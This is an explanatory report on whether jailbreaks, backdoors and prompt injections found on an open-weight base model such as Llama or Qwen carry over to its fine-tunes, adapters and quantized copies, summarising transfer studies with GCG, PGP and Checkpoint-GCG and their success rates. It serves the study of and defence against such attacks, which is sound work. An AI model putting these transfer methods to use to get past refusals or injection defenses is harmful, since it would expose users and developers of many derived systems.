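# Vulnerabilities shared by the derivatives of one open-weight base model

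## What does a derivative take over from its base model?

An open-weight model is a machine-learning model, here usually a language model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi models. Training even a small model from scratch can take more than a million hours of processor time, so most developers who want a model for a particular job modify an existing one. The existing model is the base model, and the modified model is its derivative. In this report, "base model" means any released checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) that others build on, including one that its developer has already trained to chat and to refuse harmful requests. Elsewhere the term often means only the model before that training.

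A derivative starts with all of its base model's capabilities and flaws. Three kinds of flaw matter most here. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, and one written for a base model sometimes works on its derivatives too. A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It can survive further training by people who do not know it is there. A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a model behave abnormally, usually because the model rarely or never saw it in training. Models that share a vocabulary share the entry.

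### The parts of a released model

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, publishes Qwen3-8B as a folder of files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Nearly all of the folder's 16.4 gigabytes are weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Qwen reports 8.2 billion of them, so each takes up two bytes. A 728-byte configuration file describes the architecture, including the 36 layers and the number of attention heads in each. Software needs this file to arrange the weights into matrices and apply them in the right order.

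Derivatives nearly always keep their base model's tokenizer, at most adding a few tokens. The tokenizer splits text into numbered units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a fixed vocabulary and a list of rules for joining characters. The model's weights include a row of numbers for each token, called its embedding, which represents the token inside the network. Qwen reports 6.95 billion parameters outside the embedding tables, which leaves about 1.25 billion, or 15 percent of the model, for the tables. The tokenizer has to match these weights, because with a different tokenizer, row 5,000 of the table would stand for a different piece of text.

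The last part is the chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into one stretch of text, with markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Qwen3-8B's template also contains a switch that controls whether the model reasons at length before it answers. Anyone can edit a template without changing the weights, but the edit can still change how the model behaves, because the model was trained to respond to those exact markers.

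### What each kind of modification changes

Full fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset and can change any of its weights. The architecture stays the same, and the tokenizer and template normally do too.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the base's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a d × d weight matrix W in the base, the derivative uses W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 32, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6 percent as many. Raina (2026), in *Qwen2.5-7B OpenHermes V1*, used r = 32 for one pass over 250,000 training examples. An uploader can publish A and B alone, as an "adapter". The loading code for namanadep's *Qwen2.5-7B-Manus-Distill* fetches Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Qwen and then applies the adapter, so every weight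 of the base is present and unaltered when the derivative runs. The added training can be as short as the 25 steps used for AxeronAI's *axeron-mf-35*, a LoRA derivative of the same Qwen model.

In preference training, people or another model judge which of two responses to a prompt is better, and training makes responses of the better kind more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training changes only the weights, either by updating all of them or by training an adapter. Developers often use it to teach models to refuse certain requests. According to the model card of *Llama-3.1-8B*, Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 for helpfulness and safety with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. A derivative fine-tuned from one of those chat versions takes over Meta's safety training, along with any gaps in it.

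Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and each group of neighboring weights shares a scale factor that stretches those values to the right range. The builds in basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* take up 4.2 gigabytes at 4 bits and 7.7 at 8 bits, compared with roughly 16 for the original, which uses two bytes per weight. Rounding changes nearly every weight, but only slightly, and the simplest methods don't use training data to decide how to round.

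Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The two need not share any weights or have the same size or tokenizer. If they share no weights, the student learns only from the behavior the teacher showed on the chosen prompts. In practice, distillation is often combined with inherited weights. The name of namanadep's model suggests that its teacher was some other system, but its weights are Qwen's plus an adapter. A distilled model's starting weights are therefore what matter for the question of inherited flaws.

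Hugging Face's labels do not always show what a derivative takes over from its base model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the site's "finetune" label covers full fine-tuning, distillation and RLHF. Basecompute's builds, which are only quantized, also appear under it.

### Lineages and families

A lineage is a base model together with all the models that descend from its weights. For example, Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its commercial coding model, Composer 2, from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a code-heavy data mix, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the Cursor editor. This is far more training than a typical fine-tune gets, but the weights still started as Moonshot's. Cursor later built Composer 2.5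 on the same checkpoint. The larger model it is training from scratch with SpaceXAI will start a new lineage.

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it announced Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot confirmed the connection in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced the next day.

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, and its members need not descend from one another. Hugging Face lists Qwen3.8 in one version with 27 billion parameters and another with 2.4 trillion. Neither can be a fine-tune of the other, since fine-tuning doesn't change the size of the matrices. For the older Llama 3.1 family, Meta reports training time separately for each size: 1.46 million GPU hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, 7.0 million for the 70-billion one and 30.84 million for the 405-billion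 one. Members of a family usually share much of their training data and often a tokenizer, so they may well have flaws in common. But inserting a backdoor into one member's weights after training doesn't put it in the others. A family can also contain lineages. Qwen3-8B descends from Qwen3-8B-Base, and Qwen offers an 8-bit copy of each of the two Qwen3.8 models.

### How many derivatives there are, and on how few bases

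*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides the widest map of these relations. It covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and links each one to the parent its uploader declared, whether by fine-tune, adapter, quantization or merge (which combines the weights of several parents). One of the resulting family trees starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. The base has eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Adapters and quantized copies rarely have children in the wider dataset either. Many trees are broad and shallow, though some run to nearly 40 generations.

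Laufer and colleagues also counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune and 40,922 chains of two such links, so about one fine-tune in five was built on another fine-tune rather than on an original model. A derivative's model card, the page that documents it, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and in 15 percent of parent–child pairs the license differs. The study also found a "family resemblance" among related models, but the resemblance is between their descriptions on the site, so it isn't evidence about their weights or weaknesses.

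In an August 2026 count quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. It put Qwen at 4.7 times the number of Llama repositories, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Qwen derivatives had been growing by 180 to 210 a day since the start of the year. Alibaba's own figure, reported by Fortune (2026), is more than 300,000. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compares the two figures and notes that Hugging Face sees only its own site, while Alibaba also runs the distribution platform ModelScope. That may explain part of the gap. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from the platform that hosts the models.

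New derivatives are even more concentrated, with Qwen and Meta together supplying the base for four in five. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted the derivatives of about 1,500 leading open models, excluding repackaged copies for local use and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent.

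Those shares are for developers, though, and a developer has many lineages. The Qwen3 family alone contains 66 models. The numbers for single checkpoints are far smaller. Hugging Face's family tree for spiwar's *Model Card for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* shows 2,984 fine-tunes directly under Qwen2.5-7B, and the tree for Raina's model shows 548 adapters. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B has 2,939 fine-tunes, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B has 2,831. The three Qwen figures add up to about 4 percent of all Qwen derivatives, before counting quantized copies and later generations. So a flaw in the weights of one popular checkpoint can reach thousands of public models, but probably not hundreds of thousands. A flaw in a component shared by a whole family, such as a tokenizer, could reach many more.

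These counts don't include products whose makers keep the weights private, as Cursor does with Composer 2, or products that use a model unmodified. Red Hat (2026) cites Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, as saying that the company runs Qwen in production because it is faster and cheaper than OpenAI's models. If Airbnb's Qwen model is unmodified, it has all the base model's flaws.

### Why further training leaves some behavior alone

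Training uses gradient descent. For each example, the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the desired one. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight that does not affect the output on any example stays where it was, because changing it would not lower the loss. Training therefore mainly changes the parts of the model that affect its output on the training data.

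A Hugging Face user reported training an adapter for Qwen3 on one person's chat messages, which contained no long passages of reasoning. The model picked up the chatty style, but it still reasoned at length before giving its short, colloquial reply, as Qwen3 does by default. Turning reasoning off in the chat template fixed this. This is one anecdote, and the mismatch between the template and the training data may explain most of the behavior, but people who fine-tune models will recognize it.

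A model with two weights shows the principle exactly. Suppose it gives each request a score

s = w1·x1 + w2·x2

and complies when s is above zero. Let x1 be +1 for a harmless request and −1 for a harmful one, and let x2 be the number of times some odd string of characters appears in the request. The base model has w1 = 1 and w2 = 1.5. It complies with harmless requests (s = 1) and refuses harmful ones (s = −1). But a harmful request with the string added scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the model complies. That is a jailbreak.

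Now someone fine-tunes the model on ordinary requests. None contains the string, so x2 is always 0. With the loss L = ½(s − y)², where y is the desired score, the gradients are

∂L/∂w1 = (s − y)·x1

∂L/∂w2 = (s − y)·x2 = 0

If the desired scores are 1.2 for harmless requests and −1.2 for harmful ones, w1 rises from 1 to 1.2, while w2 stays at exactly 1.5 however long training lasts. The harmful request with the string now scores −1.2 + 1.5 = 0.3, so the jailbreak still works.

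An attack can stop working on a derivative even though the weakness behind it remains. If the desired scores had been 2 and −2, w1 would have ended at 2, and the same input would have scored −0.5, a refusal. The flaw would still have been there, because w2 had not changed, and an attacker who pasted the string in twice would have got −2 + 3 = 1 and succeeded.

Distillation can give a different result in this model. A student that starts with w2 = 0 and learns to copy the base's scores on ordinary requests also gets a gradient of zero on w2, so its w2 stays at 0 and it never acquires the flaw. A student that starts from the base's weights keeps w2 = 1.5, and so keeps the flaw.

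Some weights in real networks behave like w2. In a model with separate tables for input and output, a token's row in the input table is used only when the text contains that token, so fine-tuning data without the token gives the row a gradient of zero. The row's weights may still shrink slightly, because many training programs use weight decay, which reduces all weights by a tiny fraction at every step. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.1, ten thousand steps of full fine-tuning would shrink them by about 2 percent.

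Every token that Qwen3-8B reads, however, passes through the same 36 layers, so most of the weights that process an odd string also process ordinary sentences. A single weight matrix W shows how training on one input changes the output for another. If a training token reaches W as a vector h, one step of gradient descent changes W by −η·δ·hᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The output for another input vector h′ then changes by −η·δ·(h·h′), so the size of the change depends on the overlap h·h′ between the two vectors. In the two-weight model, an ordinary request is the vector (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and the string contributes (0, 1), so the overlap is zero and the string's contribution to the score never changes. In a real network, the overlap is seldom exactly zero, and the changes add up over thousands of steps and dozens of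 layers, partly because changes in earlier layers alter h′ itself. Ordinary fine-tuning will therefore change the response to an attack, but we can't predict from theory whether the change will be large enough to make the attack fail.

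## Do jailbreaks found on a base model work on its fine-tunes?

Many jailbreaks found on a base model also work on its fine-tunes. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made jailbreaks on eight released chat models and tried them on five fine-tunes of each. With a standard attack, 9 to 40 percent of the prompts worked on both the base and the average fine-tune, depending on the base. With an attack the team designed to carry over to fine-tunes, 63 to 89 percent did.

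These rates alone don't prove that fine-tunes inherit jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks work on models with no common ancestor, and fine-tuning might make a model easier to jailbreak in general. To distinguish inheritance from these explanations, we need to know whether jailbreaks found on a fine-tune's own base model work on it more often than jailbreaks found on other base models.

### Forty fine-tunes of eight chat models

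The eight bases were chat versions of Llama 2 (two sizes), Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Baichuan2, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their developers had trained all of them to refuse harmful requests. Tan and colleagues gave each base one pass of full fine-tuning on each of five public datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics problems. The datasets contained 8,000 to 80,000 examples, and fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model took about 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

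The attacker in this study has the base model's weights and knows that the target was built on that model, but can't query the target and doesn't know how its developer fine-tuned it. An attacker could realistically know the base, since companies sometimes announce which model they built on, and Tan and colleagues cite work that identifies a model's base from its answers with over 90 percent accuracy.

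The study's measure is the transfer success rate (TSR). For N prompts made on the base,

TSR = (1/N) · Σ B(xᵢ) · D(xᵢ)

where B(xᵢ) is 1 if the base gives a harmful answer to prompt xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't, and D(xᵢ) is the same for the derivative. A prompt counts only if it works on both models. But N includes prompts that never worked on the base, so a low TSR can mean that the attack was weak to begin with, or that its successes didn't carry over.

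Dividing the TSR by the attack success rate on the base gives a retention rate, the probability that a derivative still has a flaw that its base has. This separates retention from the base's own vulnerability. Each working prompt counts as one flaw.

The table below shows this for two attacks. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is the usual automated attack on models whose weights the attacker has. PGP (Probe-Guided Projection) is the team's own attack, which favors prompts that seem likely to work on the fine-tunes too. The numbers are percentages for 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, averaged over the five fine-tunes.

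| Base model | GCG: success on base | GCG: TSR | GCG: retention | PGP: success on base | PGP: TSR | PGP: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 24 | 54 | 87 | 70 | 80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 9 | 39 | 82 | 63 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 | 12 | 36 | 96 | 76 | 79 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43 | 17 | 40 | 100 | 89 | 89 |
| Qwen 7B | 48 | 18 | 37 | 92 | 71 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 30 | 56 | 100 | 86 | 86 |
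| Gemma 7B | 64 | 24 | 38 | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72 | 40 | 55 | 99 | 86 | 86 |

GCG's TSR is low partly because the attack often fails on the base model. A GCG prompt that works on the base has roughly a 35 to 55 percent chance of working on a given fine-tune. For PGP, the chance is about 65 to 90 percent. The PGP figures are approximate because the team made a separate set of PGP prompts for each fine-tune.

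PGP also has an advantage over GCG because the attacker makes or downloads other fine-tunes of the same base and learns from them which prompts tend to carry over. The main experiment used four of these extra fine-tunes. In a smaller test on one Llama 2 7B fine-tune, TSR was 59 percent with one extra fine-tune and 67 percent with three. All the extra fine-tunes had the same training settings as the target, which a real attacker couldn't count on. But TSR hardly changed when the team varied the target's learning rate and number of training passes.

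Two other sets of harmful requests gave similar results, with TSRs of 8 to 41 percent for GCG and 54 to 93 percent for PGP.

A language model decided which answers counted as harmful. Two people then read 50 of the answers it had counted as PGP successes and found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 did not refuse the request, but they were vague, incomplete or buried in role-play. So perhaps a quarter of the successes would be of little use to an attacker.

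Success rates also vary a lot between studies of the same model. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on Llama 3 8B for the same number of steps and reported a 5 percent success rate, compared with 34 percent in the table above. They judged the answers differently, which may explain much of the gap. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

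### LoRA, RLHF and quantized derivatives

Tan and colleagues also tried PGP on other kinds of derivative, all trained on the same general-instruction dataset. Averaged over the eight bases, TSR was 75 percent for full fine-tuning and 77 percent for LoRA. With 100 prompts per model, this two-point difference could easily be chance, although one might expect LoRA to preserve more jailbreaks because it leaves the base's weights unchanged and here trained only about 0.06 percent as many new ones.

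Quantization made little difference either. Fully fine-tuned models had an average TSR of 76 percent when compressed to 8 bits and 74 percent at 4 bits. The team didn't test quantized copies of the base models, though these are among the most common derivatives on Hugging Face. Since those copies aren't fine-tuned, jailbreaks found on the base model probably work on them at least as often.

RLHF, applied on top of the fine-tuning, had the largest effect. It lowered TSR for all eight bases by 5 to 13 points, to an average of 67 percent. Existing jailbreak defenses also mostly gave modest reductions.

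The main experiment covered a narrow range of model sizes, so the team also ran PGP on five more base models, with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models seem somewhat more resistant. Average TSR for Llama 2 was 70 percent at 7 billion parameters, 63 percent at 13 billion and 59 percent at 70 billion. For Llama 3, it was 76 percent at 8 billion and 55 percent at 70 billion. The team fine-tuned the 70-billion models only with LoRA, but LoRA didn't lower the rate in smaller models, so it probably didn't cause the drop.

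A bigger gap in the evidence is that all these derivatives are lightly trained. A company that adapts a model for a chatbot may do no more training than this. But Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 far more heavily to make Composer 2, and we can't tell from the study how many of Kimi's jailbreaks would still work on Composer 2. The base models are also old. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Qwen2.5 in 2024.

### Inheritance or general weakness?

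Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. A jailbreak found on the base model might then work on the fine-tune only because the fine-tune refuses less, in which case a jailbreak developed on an unrelated model would work just as well.

Tan and colleagues gave the base models and their fine-tunes harmful requests without any jailbreak, and both refused nearly all of them. This is weak evidence that the fine-tunes are as hard to jailbreak as their bases, because a model can become easier to trick and still refuse plain requests.

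The team also ran GCG directly on the fine-tunes, as an attacker with those models' weights could. It succeeded 47 percent of the time on the fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, compared with 45 percent on Llama 2 7B itself. For each of the eight base models, the two rates were within six percentage points. These fine-tunes were therefore about as hard to break as their bases, so any general weakening from fine-tuning can't explain much of the transfer.

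As the main control, the team made GCG prompts on each base model and tried them on the fine-tunes of every base. For each group of fine-tunes, prompts made on their own base transferred significantly better than prompts made on any other. This comparison holds the target fixed, so if fine-tuning had merely made the target weaker, prompts from every base should have worked better.

Holding the target model fixed matters because models differ so much in robustness. When Wertheizer and colleagues tried GCG prompts from 18 other models on two targets, 34 percent worked on Mistral 7B and 1 percent on Llama 3 8B. Comparing transfer into Mistral with transfer into Llama would mostly measure how robust the two models are.

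One of Tan and colleagues' baselines shows how much lineage can matter even within a model family. They made a set of GCG prompts jointly on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2. These prompts succeeded 40 percent of the time on fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, but only 0.6 percent of the time on fine-tunes of Llama 2 13B, which Meta released alongside the 7B model under the same name. The 13B model is harder to break, but not nearly enough to explain the gap, since GCG succeeded 30 percent of the time when the team ran it directly on the 13B fine-tunes.

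The evidence that fine-tunes inherit a base model's vulnerabilities is good for GCG but weaker for PGP. When the comparison of sources was repeated with PGP on one fine-tune of each base, the matching base was usually the best source, but many unrelated pairs also had TSRs above 60 percent. Prompts made on Llama 2 13B had the largest reported drop, from 62 percent on that model's own fine-tune to an average of about 37 percent on the others. Prompts made on Qwen 7B worked better on the DeepSeek fine-tune than on Qwen 7B's own, which is less surprising given that PGP had its highest average TSR on DeepSeek's fine-tunes in the main experiment.

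A strong attack would therefore still often succeed even if the attacker developed it on the wrong base model. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), prompts developed on Alibaba's Qwen-Max also succeeded 80 to 100 percent of the time on four models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports high transfer rates from an open model to closed models of other families.

Some attacks require no information about the target or its base model. One such generic attack in Tan and colleagues' comparison succeeded on 11 to 25 percent of requests. On the fine-tunes of Llama 2 13B, it succeeded on 25 percent, compared with 9 percent for GCG prompts made on the base. A developer who kept the base model secret, or picked one that nobody had attacked yet, would still be exposed to attacks like these.

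The numbers suggest, as a rough rule, that the more an attack depends on the details of one model, the more ancestry affects whether it transfers.

### Predicting transfer from the base alone

If fine-tunes inherit jailbreaks, it should be possible to predict from the base model which prompts will carry over. Tan and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers that becomes the next layer's input. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no depending on whether the total is above a threshold.

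The team made GCG prompts for 400 harmful requests on each base and recorded the base's internal state at every layer. They then tried the prompts on the fine-tunes and noted which transferred. They trained the probes on the results from all but one of the fine-tunes and used them to predict which prompts would work on the one left out. They gave the probes no internal states from any fine-tune.

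For Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose through the early layers and stayed at about 75 percent or higher from roughly the 15th of 32 layers. It stayed high when the mathematics fine-tune was left out, even though none of the others had trained on mathematics. The other bases showed a similar pattern.

Whether the probes' 75 percent accuracy is better than always giving the same answer depends on which prompts the test included. About half of the GCG prompts that worked on Llama 2 7B transferred to a given fine-tune, so always giving the same answer on those prompts would be right about half the time. Only about a quarter of all GCG prompts transferred, so always answering "no" on the full set would be about 75 percent accurate. Tan and colleagues describe the probes as predicting what happens to prompts that succeed on the base, which suggests that the test included only those prompts.

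PGP uses the probes to choose prompts, so its results are separate evidence that the probes detect something that affects transfer. Giving the probes' predictions of transfer more weight in that choice raised TSR on one fine-tune of Llama 2 7B from 56 to 66 percent. Whether a jailbreak transfers therefore depends partly on properties the base model has before fine-tuning.

### Transfer within model families

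Three other studies compare related and unrelated models, but their related models are members of a family rather than a base and its fine-tunes.

Two of the studies concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used simulated workplaces where a model can send emails, move money or book travel. An attack succeeded if the model took the action the attacker wanted. The team used GCG to make injections on Qwen3-4B, selected 20 test cases in which the injections had worked, and tried those injections on seven other models. Three of these were larger Qwen3 models, which can't be fine-tunes of a 4-billion-parameter model.

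Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, studied models trained to ignore injected instructions. They developed Checkpoint-GCG, a version of GCG that uses copies of a model saved during its defensive training. Using it, they found a single string that made injections succeed in 75 percent of new test cases against a defended Llama 3 8B. They then tried the string on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a defended version of Llama 3.1 8B. The two defenses are closely related, but Yang and colleagues describe the underlying Llama models as different bases, so this is also a family pair.

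The third study, *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), trains a model to jailbreak its target over several turns of conversation, so the attack that transfers is a strategy rather than a fixed prompt.

| Study | Attack made on | Tried on | Same family? | Success on source (%) | Success on target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Three larger Qwen3 models | Yes | 48–61 | 22–36 |
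| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 48–61 | Under 2 |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 48–61 | 2–8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Defended Llama 3 8B | Defended Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 75 | 64 |
| Yang and colleagues | Defended Mistral 7B | Defended Llama 3.1 8B | No | 90 | 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Defended Qwen2 1.5B | Defended Llama 3.1 8B | No | 78 | 0 |
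| *Not All Turns Matter* | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Yes | 88 | 64 |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b | No | 88 | 45, 43 |

In each study, attacks worked better on models inside the family than on models outside it. The Qwen3 result is harder to interpret, though, because all the outside models were closed commercial models, and at least GPT-5 is hard to attack by any method. The best attack that Hofer and colleagues aimed directly at GPT-5 succeeded in under 5 percent of attempts. The transfer rate of under 2 percent may therefore reflect GPT-5's robustness more than its ancestry. A small open model from another developer would have been a fairer comparison.

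The Llama result is better controlled because the target is the same in all three rows. The strings from Mistral and Qwen worked well on the models they came from but never on Meta's, so the zeros aren't due to weak attacks. However, the comparison uses only one string from each source, and the Qwen model is much smaller than the others.

Yang and colleagues also tested attacks on their defended fine-tune of the undefended Llama 3 8B. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 6 percent of 50 test cases against the defended model. Checkpoint-GCG, which starts from the undefended base and follows the model through its defensive training, succeeded on 88 percent. An attacker with only the base and the finished model could do about as well by estimating the steps in between, which gave 90 percent success on 20 cases. The defensive training had made the weakness harder to find but had not removed it. Unlike in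 Tan and colleagues' setting, the attacker needs the derivative's weights as well as the base's.

The newest models in these family comparisons date from 2025. Neither the comparisons nor Tan and colleagues' experiments include a fine-tune of a base model released in 2026, such as Kimi K2.5 or Qwen3.8. Newer models may well resist GCG better, as the closed ones in the table seem to, but we still wouldn't know whether the jailbreaks that do work on them also work on their fine-tunes.

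### Counting prompts and counting models

TSR measures the share of prompts that transfer to a derivative, not the share of derivatives that are vulnerable. GCG's average TSR on the five fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B was 24 percent, with 21, 23, 25, 26 and 27 out of 100 prompts transferring to the individual models. PGP's lowest TSR on any of the 65 derivatives that Tan and colleagues list, which range from 1.1 to 70 billion parameters, was 52 percent. Each of these derivatives was therefore vulnerable to at least one prompt found on its base model.

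For an attacker, the relevant number is usually somewhere in between. Each of the 100 prompts carried a different harmful request, so 24 percent means that the attacker got answers to about 24 of the 100 requests. Someone who wants one particular answer can make several prompts for the same request. If each works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k prompts works is

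1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.24 and k = 10, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 94 percent if the attempts are independent. That assumption is too generous, since a model that firmly refuses one request may refuse all ten versions of it. The true figure is probably lower, but still well above 24 percent.

Hofer and colleagues' results on GPT-5 show that an average success rate can hide how many cases an attack works on. Two versions of an attack had nearly the same success rate per attempt, 4.5 and 4.7 percent. But over four independent runs, one version succeeded at least once in 30 percent of the test cases and the other in only about 14 percent, because its successes were concentrated in a few cases.

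The same uncertainty applies to how many derivatives a single prompt can break, which matters most for the risk of many systems failing at once. GCG found 45 prompts that worked on Llama 2 7B, and each worked on an average of 2.7 of the model's five fine-tunes. The published averages are compatible with about 20 of the prompts working on all five, in which case anyone who published one of them would expose all five models together. They are also compatible with no prompt working on all five and a different mix of prompts working on each fine-tune.

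## Why do some adversarial inputs carry over while others fail?

An adversarial input, such as a jailbreak prompt or a doctored image, is designed to make a model misbehave. The main explanation for why these inputs transfer between models is that two models make the same mistake on an input when they represent it similarly. A model's representation is the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's representations, so it should be unusually vulnerable to jailbreaks that work on the base model.

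This explains why ancestry matters, but not why so many jailbreaks fail on fine-tunes of the model they were made for. To explain that, we also need to know by how wide a margin an attack succeeds on the base model.

### Similar representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested the explanation on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They set out their method in an earlier version, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded how each model represented them about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations in that model. The similarity of two models is

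J = (neighbor links found in both models) / (neighbor links found in either model)

If the models agree on 50 of a typical prompt's 100 neighbors, J is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure works for models of different sizes, and because the prompts are harmless, it doesn't depend on how the models refuse.

The team then applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten responses from every model to each prompt. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A jailbreak's strength on a model is the mean of its ten scores, and the jailbreak succeeds if the highest score reaches 0.5.

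The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Prediction was never poor between very similar models, but it was good between some dissimilar ones, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for this kind of transfer. The pattern was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters. These results measure how well strength ranks the prompts, so they aren't comparable with the transfer success rates in the previous section, which measure the share of prompts that transfer.

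Similar models often have similar training data too, which might be the real reason jailbreaks transfer between them. Angell and colleagues therefore used distillation to make models more similar. They trained three student models on answers that a teacher from another family gave to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in each student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. Similarity rose most when Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B. It went from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that the two models agreed on about 59 of a prompt's 100 neighbors instead of 44. For all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, although no student had seen its teacher respond to a harmful request.

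This is good evidence that similarity matters, but distillation also changes which jailbreaks are strong on the student. If the extra refusals made the student harder to break, the jailbreaks that still worked on it would be more powerful and might transfer better to any model. Testing them on a third, unrelated model would help rule this out. The team wrote that distillation "causally" increases transfer in the abstract on the conference's website, but used the safer word "systematically" in the published abstract.

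Wertheizer and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, training small adapters that push a model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of another model. Across their full set of 2,000 transferred prompts, the success rate on Mistral 7B fell from 36 to 1.1 percent. However, the training also pulled those representations toward refusal, and direct attacks on the defended models became less successful in 21 of 25 tests. The models had become harder to break in general, so lower similarity may explain only part of the drop.

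In their measurements, similarity tracked transfer closely within groups of architecturally related models, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between groups the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer. One likely reason is that some models are much easier to break than others, which a similarity score doesn't measure. This matters less for a base and its fine-tunes, which Tan and colleagues found about equally easy to break.

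### Attacks on the input and attacks on internal states

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's input, which change the text or pixels it receives, can transfer between models that merely behave alike. In their account, attacks on internal states, which add numbers directly to a representation inside the model, normally transfer only if the models also use the same internal coordinates.

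Suppose models A and B each hold two internal numbers. A outputs the first, while B stores the same two numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second. The two models give the same output for every input, so any change to the input changes both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds 2 to the first internal number in each model, A's output rises by 2 and B's doesn't change.

The general version uses a model whose output is w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation of input x and w is a list of weights. A second model represents x as Q⁻¹φ(x) and uses the weights Qᵀw, so the matrix Q cancels and the outputs are identical. Adding δ to the representation changes the first model's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. Gupta and colleagues proved that if Q is a random rotation (or reflection) in H dimensions, the strongest attack on the first model has an average effect of zero on the second.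 The typical size of the effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first model, is about

√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, a common size for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is 1.2 percent, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. The team acknowledges that real models differ by more than a rotation, but its experiments support the same conclusion.

Researchers trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data, varying only the random seed. Pixel changes made to fool some of the classifiers fooled the others almost as often, but changes to their inner layers mostly failed to transfer. Sharing an architecture and training data therefore doesn't give two models the same internal coordinates, which is a reason to expect less transfer between separately trained models in the same family than between models descended from the same base model.

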